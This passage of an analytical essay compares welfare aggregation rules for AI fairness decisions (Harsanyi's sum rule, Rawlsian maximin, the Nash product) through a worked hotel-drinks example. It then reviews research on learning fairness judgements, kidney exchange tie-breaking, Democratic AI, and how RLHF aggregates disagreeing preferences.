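The argument from uptake is uncomfortable because it applies just as well to prejudices as to fair judgements. If customers avoided a robot that served women first and liked one that served men first, the manufacturer would have the same commercial reason to follow their preference. Das recalls the Seattle committee that decided in the 1960s which patients would receive dialysis. It relied heavily on patients' supposed social worth, particularly their economic status. Local people might have tolerated a machine trained on the committee's decisions, at least if they expected it to choose them for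 treatment.

A designer should therefore treat expected resistance as one drawback among others. It can be serious enough to decide the matter, as it would be if a third of hospitals switched the system off. But it is evidence about how people will react to the system, and the designer still needs a separate reason to think the objectors are right.

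## Can a principle settle the choice without intuitions?

A designer who distrusts popular judgements could instead start from a few general principles that seem too obvious to need a survey, and work out which welfare rule follows from them. If the principles were secure, it wouldn't matter that most people who play the hotel manager serve cup 2.

Harsanyi made the best-known attempt to settle the choice by principle in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He also argued for the sum rule from behind a veil of ignorance. Economists had criticised the idea that social welfare is a sum of utilities. One of them, Abram Bergson, had recommended a more general welfare function, whose form each person could choose freely according to her own value judgements. Harsanyi tried to show that a few premises about risk leave very little choice about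 that form.

### How a wheel defeats cup 2

Harsanyi's theorem is about prospects, which are chances of various outcomes, such as a coin toss between two drinks. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, present it with these premises:

- Each person's ranking of prospects, by how good they are for her, follows expected utility theory. Every outcome has a utility for her, and one prospect is better for her than another exactly when its average utility, weighted by probability, is higher.
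- The moral ranking of prospects, by how good they are overall, also follows expected utility theory.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this ex-ante Pareto, because it compares people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome.

It follows that the moral ranking is a weighted sum of people's utilities.

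If the figures in the drinks table are utilities of this kind, these premises rule out cup 2, the cup most people would serve, as the best choice, without any assumption about sums or fairness. Suppose the manager can spin a wheel that selects cup 3 with a probability of 80% and cup 4 with a probability of 20%. Guest A can expect 5.6 from the wheel ($0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 12$) and guest B can expect 9.2 ($0.8 \times 11 + 0.2 \times 2$), while cup 2 gives them 5 and 8. The wheel is better for both guests, so by ex-ante Pareto it is better overall. But under expected utility theory, the wheel's moral value is an average of the values of cups 3 and 4, and an average can't be higher than both of the numbers it comes from. At least one of those cups must therefore be better than cup 2.

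The general proof is easier to follow if the manager can serve the guests separately. Let each guest's utility run from 0 for the worst drink to 1 for the best, and let $V(a,b)$ be the moral value of an outcome worth $a$ to A and $b$ to B, with $V(0,0) = 0$. Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives both guests a good drink, worth $a$ and $b$, and tails gives both their worst. In the second, heads gives A her good drink and B his worst, and tails does the reverse. Either way, each guest has an even chance of the good drink, so by ex-ante Pareto the two tosses are equally good overall. Taking averages on both sides gives

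$$\tfrac12 V(a,b) + \tfrac12 V(0,0) = \tfrac12 V(a,0) + \tfrac12 V(0,b), \quad\text{so}\quad V(a,b) = V(a,0) + V(0,b).$$

The weights come from a second step. A drink with utility $a$ is as good for A as a lottery that gives her best drink with probability $a$ and her worst drink otherwise. If B has his worst drink either way, ex-ante Pareto implies that $V(a,0) = a\,V(1,0)$. Similarly, $V(0,b) = b\,V(0,1)$. Writing $w_A$ for $V(1,0)$ and $w_B$ for $V(0,1)$, the moral value of the outcome is $w_A a + w_B b$.

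Gustafsson and Kowalczyk attribute the addition mainly to expected utility theory, where values combine in the same way as probabilities. But comparing the two tosses depends just as much on ex-ante Pareto. In the first toss, the guests always do well or badly together, while the second always leaves one of them with the worst drink. Someone who cares about equality will prefer the first toss, but that preference violates ex-ante Pareto because each guest's own chances are the same in both tosses. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that people who value equality in itself have a principled reason to reject the premise.

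The manager could also reject it because of the wheel. She knows before she spins it that she will think the result, whether cup 3 or cup 4, is worse than cup 2. Greaves cites a related argument by Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, who hold that one should decide as one would with full information. But both guests would ask for the wheel, and a manager who refuses has to tell them that she is protecting one of them from a gamble that both want to take.

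### A coin toss between equals

The manager could instead accept that the wheel is better than cup 2 but deny that its moral value is just the average of the two cups' values. The economist Peter Diamond defended a position like this in 1967. Suppose a parent has one cinema ticket and two children who want it equally. Giving it to the first child is as good as giving it to the second. By expected utility theory, a coin toss between them is then as good as either, so the parent may as well hand the ticket to the first child. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both children a chance. He accepted expected utility theory for a person's own choices, but he thought society also has reason to care about how a choice is made.

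Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people should meet higher standards of rationality when they decide for others than when they decide for themselves. He also argued that everyone has already been through a great lottery, in which birth and circumstances gave them their place in life, so another lottery adds nothing. This second argument is too broad, because it would also excuse a manager who settles every tie in favour of the guest she met first.

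A better defence of Harsanyi is based on what happens after the coin lands. If tossing is better than handing the ticket to either child, the parent should want to toss again whichever child the coin picks, and she would never hand the ticket over. Diamond's supporters can answer that the losing child has now had her chance. That seems right, but then giving a child the ticket after a toss is a different outcome from giving it to her without one. Harsanyi's theorem can accommodate this if the other child's utility is lower when nobody gave her a chance, but somebody has to decide how much lower without help from the theorem.

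Expected utility theory also assumes that for any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, challenges this with an argument by the philosopher Ruth Chang. Someone may find that apple pie tastes neither better nor worse than lemon sorbet. If they were equally good, whipped cream that improves the pie should make it better than the sorbet. But she may still find neither better, in which case they weren't equal. Chang calls such options "on a par". Cups 2 and 3 may be like this, since raising A's enjoyment of cup 2 from 5 to 5.1 would hardly settle the choice for someone torn between them.

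Goodman concludes that only people can commit to one conception of fairness, which they can then build into an AI system. A robot can still choose a cup, but that conclusion means one of Harsanyi's premises already assumes an answer to every hard case.

### Which numbers go into the sum?

Someone who accepts all of Harsanyi's premises still doesn't know which cup to serve, because the theorem doesn't fix the weights. Earlier, giving A's utility modestly more weight moved the choice from cup 3 to cup 4. The weight $w_A$ is the moral value of giving A her best drink while B has his worst. To set the weights, the manager has to compare that value with the value of the reverse, which is the kind of conflict she hoped the theorem would resolve.

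d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, obtain equal weights by adding an anonymity axiom, under which it makes no difference who has which utility. This axiom is attractive only if a unit of A's utility represents as much good as a unit of B's. How A ranks gambles for herself and how B ranks them for himself can't establish a common unit. Greaves accepts for this reason that Harsanyi established a weighted sum at most.

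The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem come from how people rank gambles, while the guests in the drinks example rated how much they enjoy each drink. Suppose that each guest finds a drink rated 6 exactly as good as a coin toss between drinks rated 4 and 12, although the toss has an average rating of 8. One utility scale that fits this caution gives a drink rated $r$ a utility of $-1/r$. Adding these utilities with equal weights gives the earlier welfare formula with $\alpha = 2$, which selects cup 2. The wheel argument against cup 2 also fails, because A would now rather have cup 2 than take the risk. So the theorem rules out cup 2 if the guests rank gambles by their average rating, but allows it if they are cautious enough.

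The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected to Harsanyi on these grounds. They argued that his result applied only to utilities derived from gambles and not to well-being, which might follow a different scale. Greaves replies that words like "well-being" did not refer to one precise scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to choose one. If this is right, the dispute is largely about words. But a designer still has to decide whether the robot should ask guests for ratings or offer them gambles, and her decision can change the cup. Sen acknowledged the source of his own numbers in an imagined conversation that Greaves quotes, where a character speaking for him says that they "reflect my introspection on the subject as do yours".

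### Rawls and the worst-off guest

Rawls also tried to derive a principle from a choice behind the veil of ignorance. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argues that people choosing principles for their society behind the veil would give priority to the worst-off. His reasons are that they have no basis for estimating their chances of occupying each position, they care little about gains above a secure minimum, and other principles could leave them in a position they could not tolerate.

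Rawls's argument depends most on his choosers having no probabilities for the positions they might occupy. Harsanyi's argument from the veil treats every position as equally likely, so Rawls has to give people a reason not to do the same. Greaves describes the maximin rule that Rawls's choosers follow as "highly non-standard" compared with ordinary decision theory. Rawls's reasons for the rule also don't apply to the hotel guests. A guest who is equally likely to be A or B knows her chances, would gladly have 11 instead of 5, and can tolerate a drink she rates at 2.

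Harsanyi's 1975 case against maximin rests on the reader's judgement that its results are absurd in certain examples. In one, a New Yorker has a choice between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. She would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash, so under maximin she should take the dull job. In another, a society can use spare resources to offer advanced teaching to a gifted mathematician, or extra training to someone with a severe intellectual disability who would gain very little from it. Maximin requires the training, because the disabled person is worse off either way.

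Rawls had already restricted his principle in a 1974 article, *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, where he wrote that it does not apply to small-scale situations, such as how a doctor should treat patients or how a university should treat its students. It is a principle for a society's basic institutions, and it measures how well off people are by their income, opportunities and other all-purpose goods, not by how much they enjoy things. Harsanyi found it odd that a fundamental moral principle should depend on the number of people involved. But the situations differ in more than number, because people can leave a hotel but live their whole lives under their country's laws and economy.

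The restriction protects Rawls from many of the counterexamples, but it also means that his argument about justice can't justify a drinks robot's choice. If cup 2 is the right choice, it is right for some other reason. The case for following his principle would be stronger for an AI system that helped to set a country's tax rates.

### Nash's axioms

Nash's theory of bargaining avoids comparing one person's utility with another's. He looked for a solution to two-person bargaining problems that satisfies four axioms:

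- Efficiency: no available prospect is better for one person and at least as good for the other.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both people gain equally.
- Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of one person's utility scale does not change the choice.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that would not have been chosen does not change the choice.

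Nash proved that choosing the largest Nash product is the only solution that satisfies all four. His proof allows lotteries. In the drinks example, if both guests would have nothing without the drink, the best lottery picks cup 4 about 36% of the time and cup 3 the rest. A can then expect 6.89 and B 7.75, for a product of about 53.4, compared with 44 for cup 3 alone.

To see why the axioms lead there, we can measure A's utility in units of 6.89 and B's in units of 7.75, which scale invariance permits. This wheel then gives each guest exactly 1, and no cup or mixture of cups gives the two guests a total above 2. A larger menu containing every pair of gains that adds up to 2 or less would be unchanged if the guests swapped places, so by symmetry and efficiency each guest should get 1 from it. The real menu is this larger one with some options removed, and it still includes the wheel. By the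 last axiom the wheel remains the right choice, and by scale invariance it is also right in the original units.

The result depends mostly on scale invariance, which makes the guests' positions look alike even if one stands to gain far more than the other. It also depends on the last axiom, which Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced with the condition that a person should not lose when the menu improves in her favour. Their solution gives each person the same fraction of the most she could have gained. In the drinks example, it raises the probability of cup 4 from 36% to 45%.

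Kaneko and Nakamura (1979) turned the Nash product into a rule for ranking prospects in a society of any size. Their axioms are a Pareto condition, anonymity, continuity and an independence condition, which makes the social ranking of two prospects depend only on how each person ranks gambles involving those prospects and a fixed origin. They replace Nash's no-agreement point with this origin, which they place at one of the worst states imaginable for everyone.

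Moving this starting point can change the choice, as it did earlier when A brought a drink of her own. Suppose the worst imaginable state is 1,000 units below having no drink for A and 500 units below it for B. The product is then highest for cup 3. If the worst state is instead 500 units below for A and 1,000 for B, the product is highest for cup 4. When the starting point is this far away, the Nash product behaves almost like a weighted sum that gives more weight to whoever is closer to the worst state. The manager would have to work out how each guest compares a better drink with a small risk of catastrophe, which is a strange requirement for serving drinks.

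### Does B enjoy drinks less, or report lower numbers?

Earlier, halving B's ratings changed the sum rule's choice. Now suppose they are a quarter of their original size. Cup 2 is then worth 5 to A and 2 to B, cup 3 is worth 4 to A and 2.75 to B, and cup 4 is worth 12 to A and 0.5 to B.

| Rule | Choice with B's original ratings | Choice with B's ratings divided by four |
|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | Cup 3 (total 15) | Cup 4 (total 12.5) |
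| Maximin | Cup 2 (lowest 5) | Cup 3 (lowest 2.75) |
| Nash product, with no drink worth 0 | Cup 3 (product 44) | Cup 3 (product 11) |

If B has just used a shorter scale, the choices under the sum rule and maximin have both changed for no good reason. Under the sum rule, B now gets his least favourite of these three drinks because he gives lower scores. Maximin shifts in his favour because those scores make him look like the worse-off guest. A guest who understood the rule could exploit this by exaggerating his enjoyment under the sum rule or understating it under maximin.

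But B may really enjoy drinks only a quarter as much as A does. If so, the difference is relevant, and the Nash product leaves it out. This is harmless with drinks but less so when one person wants relief from severe pain and another wants a softer pillow. Under scale invariance, doubling either person's gain counts equally, however large that gain was to begin with.

Many economists avoid the problem by refusing to compare utilities between people. Ng argues in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that questions of distribution require such comparisons. He proposes a unit based on the work of the economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. If A can notice 12 steps between no drink and her favourite, and B can notice only three between no drink and his, the manager can count both in the same unit. But she still has to accept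 that one noticeable step matters equally for everyone. A person who notices finer differences would then have a larger claim on the robot, and we can't tell from facts about perception alone that she should.

A simpler method is to give each guest's favourite drink a score of 1 and having no drink a score of 0. This cancels any change in B's units. With the original menu, maximin still selects cup 2. But suppose the bar also has a drink that A would rate 40 and B would rate 0. A's other scores shrink, because they are now fractions of 40, and maximin moves from cup 2 to cup 4. The manager changes her choice between two drinks because of a third that she would never serve. (These figures, like those for the wheels and distant origins, are calculations from the drinks example.)

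### Agreements that nobody has time to make

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that an AI system should do what the affected people would agree to under suitable conditions. This would stop one party from imposing its values on the rest. Since people can't negotiate over every decision, the system needs ways of approximating their agreement that use fewer resources. It can simulate a negotiation, work out what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or apply a rule that usually gives the result people would agree to.

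For example, a town bans noise after 10 pm, but every affected neighbour has accepted an invitation to a New Year's Eve party and agreed to the noise. A system can permit an exception if it treats the ban as an approximation of what neighbours would agree to, but not if it has only the rule.

Levine and colleagues define the ideal agreement as the one with the largest Nash product, which multiplies together each party's gain over a "non-cooperative baseline". The system chooses the method with the highest expected product after subtracting a penalty for the resources the method uses. More careful thought is therefore worthwhile when the expected improvement in the agreement outweighs the added penalty.

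One of the Nash product's main attractions is that the choice of action doesn't depend on the units each person uses to report enjoyment. Subtracting a penalty for simulating a negotiation removes this advantage. Suppose the simulation would lead the robot to serve cup 3 instead of cup 2, raising the product from 40 to 44, and the penalty is 5. The simulation isn't worthwhile, because the gain is only 4. If B reports the same enjoyment on a scale twice as long, the products are 80 and 88, and the gain of 8 exceeds the penalty. The choice now depends on the units, so somebody has to set them. The formula also gives a lot of power to a person with nothing to gain, because the product is zero if an action greatly benefits 999 people but leaves one exactly where she started.

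Levine and colleagues tested a simple version by prompting four language models to reason in different ways about 240 invented cases. In half of them, following a familiar rule prevented an outcome that would benefit everyone. One case involves opening a protected file that belongs to a research collaborator whom nobody can reach. Models that simulated a negotiation were nearly always right but produced the most text. Models that relied on rules produced little text but did badly on the hard cases. Models that first decided which method to use came in between.

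These results suggest that a model can save effort without losing much accuracy, but accuracy here means agreement with labels the researchers set by the contractualist ideal, which a simulated negotiation is meant to find. So the experiment doesn't test whether that ideal is right. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that a system could instead aim for the largest total benefit or for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They describe the Nash product as one compelling way to formalise the problem, and an engineer who found another more compelling would build a different system.

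### Why accept the axioms?

Moore and colleagues write that decision theorists use "a degree of aesthetic judgement, or intuition" when they define the axioms of a welfare rule. Some axioms rely on this judgement more than others. Almost everyone would accept without an example that the manager shouldn't make both guests worse off, as she would by serving cup 1 instead of cup 2. Anonymity is nearly as easy to accept for a hotel manager, although a parent may reject it when her own child is involved.

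The case for other axioms depends much more on what they imply. Ex-ante Pareto sounds like the principle that excludes cup 1, but it also applies to gambles, where it conflicts with a concern for equality. Many people would accept it in the abstract but hesitate on seeing that it rules out cup 2. Diamond used a case to reject expected utility theory for social choices, and Harsanyi used cases to reject maximin. The case for scale invariance depends instead largely on whether anyone can compare utilities between people. If Ng is right that we can, much of the reason for imposing it on a fair decision-maker disappears.

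A designer can also skip the derivation and choose a welfare function that suits the task. Chen and Hooker recommend this for AI systems such as one that decides on mortgages, where the bank would predict which applicants will repay and then choose the loans that maximise the function. They say the suitable function depends on the application, since reducing inequality may matter most in one setting and helping the disadvantaged in another. This is sensible, but the designer must judge what each setting calls for, and an axiom that holds everywhere can't supply that judgement.

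So a designer can't avoid intuitions by reasoning from principles, though she can change which intuitions she relies on. She might reasonably trust a simple principle more than a quick choice between four cups, especially knowing that a question's wording affects people's answers. But a principle covers every case, including ones nobody had in mind when accepting it, so one mistake in it can affect many more cases than a mistake about one table of drinks.

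The derivations also suggest better survey questions. Gates and colleagues offered participants four cups and no wheel. If participants chose cup 2, a researcher could show them the wheel that gives both guests more on average, explain that both guests would prefer it, and ask whether they still want cup 2. Those who switched would be accepting ex-ante Pareto. The researcher could then ask them which cup they would serve if the wheel were broken. Those who went back to cup 2 would be siding with Diamond against Harsanyi.

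## How would an AI learn a fairness judgement?

A household robot can't survey the public before every dinner, so it has to infer from a limited number of answers what people would think about menus they never saw. Gates and colleagues point to an existing method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program looks for the goals that best explain someone's behaviour. Engineers have used it to learn driving styles. But the method handles one person's preferences at a time, and a robot that cooks for a family has to learn both what each member wants and how people think a fair cook would combine those wants when they conflict.

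### What people want and how to combine it

In the drinks experiment, the table listed what the guests wanted, so participants' choices showed only how they would combine those wants. A real robot must estimate both the wants and the rule for combining them, and a mistake about either can lead to the wrong drink. Suppose it has correctly learned maximin but estimates guest A's enjoyment of cup 3 as 6 instead of 4. It then serves cup 3, as it would if it had learned the sum rule. The same ambiguity arises when the robot learns from a human manager. A manager who serves cup 3 may care most about the total, or she may care most about the worst-off guest and be wrong about what A likes.

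People also have preferences about what others get. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called these preferences "external" and called preferences about what one gets oneself "personal". In one of his examples, a town chooses between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. If the town adds up everybody's preferences, each swimmer's wish counts once on his own behalf and again through his admirers.

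The same thing can happen with drinks. Suppose B is fond of A and adds half of her enjoyment to his own rating of each drink. His ratings of cups 2, 3 and 4 rise from 8, 11 and 2 to 10.5, 13 and 8. The sum rule now selects cup 4, with a total of 20, and so does maximin, because the lower of the cup's two ratings is 8. B's kindness leaves him worse off under both rules, because cup 4 is the drink he himself likes least.

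If B enjoys seeing A happy, his higher ratings seem accurate as reports of how he would feel, but not as reports of what he thought A deserved. The difference is clearer with hostile preferences. If ten people elsewhere in the hotel dislike A's religion and would rather she had nothing, a system that adds up their ratings counts their hostility the same way it counts thirst.

Views about fairness can count twice in this way too. Suppose a designer chooses the Nash product because surveys show that people favour it. Cup 3 has a product of 44 and cup 2 has 40, so the robot would serve cup 3. But both guests think cup 2 is fairer, and each adds 2 points to their rating of it. Its product rises to 70, and the robot serves cup 2. Opinions about fairness have affected the result through both the public's survey answers, which determined the rule, and the guests' ratings.

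A designer can reduce the problem by asking people separately how much they would enjoy each drink themselves and what a manager with no stake should serve. People may not keep the two answers entirely separate, but a single question such as "Which is better?" doesn't prompt them to distinguish what they would enjoy from what the manager should serve.

### A formula for choosing drinks

Gates and colleagues gave each drink a score under each of their four rules (maximin, the sum rule, maximax and inequality aversion). They then divided by the highest score in the table, so that the best drink under any rule scores 1. In the drinks example, the worst-off guest gets 3, 5, 4 and 2 from the four cups, so the maximin scores are 0.6, 1, 0.8 and 0.4. If $F(o)$ is the list of four scores for drink $o$ and $\theta$ is a list of four weights, the probability that a person chooses drink $o_k$ is

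$$P(o_k) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot F(o_k)}}{\sum_j e^{\theta\cdot F(o_j)}},$$

where $\theta\cdot F(o)$ multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. No weight can be negative, and the four weights must add up to 1. For each participant, Gates and colleagues looked for the weights that made her actual choices most probable.

Consider someone whose weight is entirely on maximin. The formula gives her probabilities of about 22%, 33%, 27% and 18% for cups 1 to 4. Someone who strictly followed maximin would choose cup 2 every time, but the formula expects her to choose another cup two times out of three. No choice of weights can fix this. Since every weighted score lies between 0 and 1, no drink can be more than about 2.7 times as probable as another, and the best of four drinks can never reach 48%. (These percentages, like the drinks calculations below, do not come from the paper.)

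The model can still predict which drink people favour. Its 73% accuracy for the human manager came from taking the most probable drink as the prediction, and cup 2 is the most probable whether its probability is 33% or 99%. But a designer who wants to use people's judgement as evidence also needs to know how firmly they hold it, and the model's probabilities barely reflect that. The easiest solution is to let the weights add up to more than 1. With a weight of 10 on maximin, the probability of cup 2 rises to 86%, and cup 3 gets most of the rest. Gates and colleagues kept the total at 1 because they wanted to compare the rules' relative importance.

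Fixing the total also affects that comparison. When Gates and colleagues treated all the choices as if a single person had made them, the best fit put a weight of 1 on maximin and 0 on everything else, in all four versions where participants had no stake. People who also cared about the total could produce the same result. A person who gave equal weight to the worst-off guest and the total would choose cup 2, which has an average score of 0.93 under the two rules, compared with 0.90 for cup 3. Yet fitting the model to that one choice puts all the weight on maximin. The model can't predict a choice with near certainty, so it tends to fit best when it puts all the weight on the rule that best separates the chosen drinks from the others.

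The results also depend on how one combines people's judgements. Behind the veil of ignorance, pooling everyone's choices gave weights of 0.52 for maximin, 0.48 for the sum rule and zero for maximax. Averaging the participants' individual weights instead gave maximax more weight than the sum rule. Gates and colleagues suggest that a few people followed maximax very consistently, which would show up in an average of individual weights but not in the pooled choices. A designer who wants a single public rule has to choose between these methods, which is also a small decision about how to treat minorities.

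### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Researchers have also built people's judgements into working algorithms. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) did this for kidney exchanges in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, either in pairs or in larger rings. An algorithm looks for the combination of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several combinations often tie, and details of the software determine which one is chosen.

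Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people to name four features of patients that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was the most popular feature to consider (80 mentions for and 10 against), although the instructions had given it as an example. Behaviour that affects health came next, followed by general health. Most people did not find it acceptable to consider race. In a second survey, 289 people chose between hypothetical patients who differed only in age, drinking habits and whether they had skin cancer in remission. These features gave eight kinds of patient, and everyone judged all 28 pairs. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank was chosen in 94% of comparisons. A 70-year-old who was otherwise the same was chosen in 56%, and a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission was chosen in 44%.

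Freedman and colleagues used these answers to estimate a weight for each kind of patient. The algorithm uses the weights only to break ties. If one combination saves three patients and another saves two, it always chooses the first, however highly people rate the patients in the second. In simulations, the exact weights made little difference as long as they ranked patients in the same order. But using weights instead of none considerably raised or lowered the chances of being chosen for pairs with hard-to-match combinations of blood types, depending on the weights they were given.

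This is a cautious way to use a fairness judgement. People's judgements only decide between matchings that have the most transplants possible, so they have even less power than they would as a constraint. A mistaken judgement therefore can't reduce the number of transplants in a matching, but it can still change who gets one, and it mainly harms patients who were already hard to match.

The first survey also filtered out features that people rejected, so the comparisons never included them. However, it recorded only what came to mind. Freedman and colleagues note that more people might have approved of considering criminal records if asked about them directly. They present the method as a proof of concept and say that real use would need to involve policymakers, doctors and patients.

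Later researchers have mostly examined its assumptions. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) uses data from the same research group at Duke University and focuses on differences between people's priorities. Even one person's answers can vary from week to week, as the studies of repeated kidney questions showed.

### Models that vote on food donations

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee and colleagues kept people's views separate for longer. They worked with a charity that collects surplus food and decides which organisation receives each donation. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's employees each built a computer model of their own priorities, such as how much weight to give poverty relative to distance. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings with the Borda count, which gives an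 option one point for each alternative below it in each ranking.

Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. Lee and colleagues also reported that the algorithm's food distribution improved, and that building the models exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's staff had made decisions.

Separate models let the designer see which groups disagree about a donation and change how the votes count without questioning everyone again, which a single set of weights doesn't allow. But these voters had a stake in the outcome, so an organisation that gives priority to small charities may do so because it believes this is fair or because it is small itself. The designer can't tell which from a model of its choices, and adding more comparisons wouldn't help.

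### A scheme that won votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used a learning system to search for a policy that people would vote for, without first deciding what fairness requires. Groups of four played an investment game for real money. In each of ten rounds, players received coins and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a policy then divided it among the players. In the unequal versions, one "head" player received 10 coins per round and the three "tail" players each received fewer.

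The system had to compete with three schemes. The strict egalitarian scheme gives everyone an equal share. The libertarian scheme returns each player's own contribution plus 60%. The liberal egalitarian scheme pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, so a player who gives 2 coins out of 2 earns as much as one who gives 10 out of 10. The table, calculated from the rules of the game, shows what each player has at the end of a round if the tail players receive 2 coins and contribute both.

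| Scheme | Head contributes all 10 coins | Head contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Head 6.4, each tail 6.4 | Head 12.4, each tail 2.4 |
| Libertarian | Head 16, each tail 3.2 | Head 10, each tail 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Head 6.4, each tail 6.4 | Head 10, each tail 3.2 |

Tail players earn the most when the head, the richest player, contributes under one of the egalitarian schemes, but under either scheme the head earns more by keeping the coins. A popular scheme therefore has to redistribute money without discouraging the head from contributing.

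Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how earlier participants had played and voted, then used reinforcement learning to find a scheme that won as many simulated votes as possible. They tested this scheme on new people, added their data and repeated the process. In the main experiments, 2,508 participants played under two schemes and voted on which to use for a further paid game. The learned scheme received 66% of votes against strict egalitarianism, 61% against libertarianism and 54.5% against liberal egalitarianism. When the starting coins were most unequal, it had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian scheme.

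The learned scheme resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players to divide the fund and paid them £2 for every vote they won, but 63% of new players preferred the learned scheme to the former players' divisions.

Another comparison shows why training on human behaviour mattered. Koster and colleagues trained a second system on simulated players who maximised their own winnings. When the starting coins were unequal, it directed most of the money to the tail players, who held three of the four votes. Real head players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everybody, and 57% of participants preferred the scheme trained on human behaviour.

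These votes are not fairness judgements in the sense used so far, because the players knew their positions and would be paid under the winning scheme. A tail player might vote for that scheme because she thinks it is fair or because it pays her well. The failure of the second system doesn't show which, since a selfish tail player would also reject a scheme that makes the head stop contributing. Researchers could learn about fairness judgements by showing the same games to observers with nothing to gain and asking them to vote.

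Koster and colleagues later used a similar method in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour on a common pool resource problem* (2024). This time the system maximised the players' total return instead of their votes. It still found a policy that gave players roughly equal gains, because sharing widely kept people contributing. In games like these, a scheme that looks fair may be a good way to follow the sum rule.

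### What preference training does with disagreement

Language models learn from people's choices on a much larger scale, usually without anyone asking those people separately about fairness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers and pick the better one. Engineers fit a score $r$ to each answer so that the probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))})$, then train the model to produce answers with high scores. The formula gives each answer a single score, as if everyone had the same preferences.

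*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that when people disagree, standard preference training in effect ranks answers by their Borda count. This is how often an answer wins against the other answers, averaged over the people who made the comparisons.

Suppose five people each compare every pair of the drinks and pick the one they would enjoy more. Three have guest A's tastes and two have guest B's.

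| Cup | Against cup 1 | Against cup 2 | Against cup 3 | Against cup 4 | Average | Total enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0% | 0% | 40% | 13% | 17 |
| 2 | 100% | – | 60% | 40% | 67% | 31 |
| 3 | 100% | 40% | – | 40% | 60% | 34 |
| 4 | 60% | 60% | 60% | – | 60% | 40 |

Cup 4 beats every other cup by a majority and has the largest total. But the fitted scores put cup 2 first because it has the highest average. Its average is higher than cup 4's because everyone prefers it to cup 1, whereas the two people with B's tastes prefer cup 1 to cup 4. If the designer leaves cup 1 out, the averages for cups 2, 3 and 4 become 50%, 40% and 60%, and cup 4 comes first. The choice between two good drinks therefore depends on whether a bad one was in the comparisons, which violates the last of Nash's axioms, the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

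The system hasn't learned to protect the worst-off, since nothing in the training refers to how well off anyone is. A designer who looks at the first ranking could think it had, because Cup 2 is also the maximin choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. The designer can see from a wide range that people may disagree about the answer, but she still has to decide what to do.

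Chakraborty and colleagues made that decision explicitly in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). Their method sorts the people who made the comparisons into groups with similar preferences and fits separate scores for each group. It then trains the model to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. In their experiments, this improved results for minority groups by more than 33% over ordinary training, without making the majority's results worse. In the drinks example, the method would choose cup 2 whether or not cup 1 was available, even if only one person in a thousand had B's tastes.

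However, comparisons show only the differences between scores. If we add 5 to every score in group A, the formula predicts the same choices, but the lower of the two groups' scores is now highest for cup 3 (9 for A and 11 for B) instead of cup 2 (10 and 8). Before the system can follow maximin, somebody has to decide which levels of satisfaction in the two groups are equal. This is the old problem of comparing people's utilities, and collecting more comparisons can't solve it.

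A system can also struggle to find the groups. If each person compares only one pair, the designer can't tell whether the people who prefer cup 4 to cup 2 are the same people who prefer cup 2 to cup 3. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) cites a related result by Ge and colleagues that sparse comparisons cannot provide the information about a population that a system needs to take inequality into account.

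Preference training can produce poor results even for a designer who only wants the sum rule. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves. Distortion depends on $\beta$, which measures how reliably a person picks the answer she prefers. For large $\beta$, ordinary RLHF has a distortion of at least about $\beta$, so if $\beta$ is 10, users could end up with roughly a tenth of the average utility they might have had. Engineers also usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. With this penalty, distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$ or have no limit, depending on which pairs of answers people compared.

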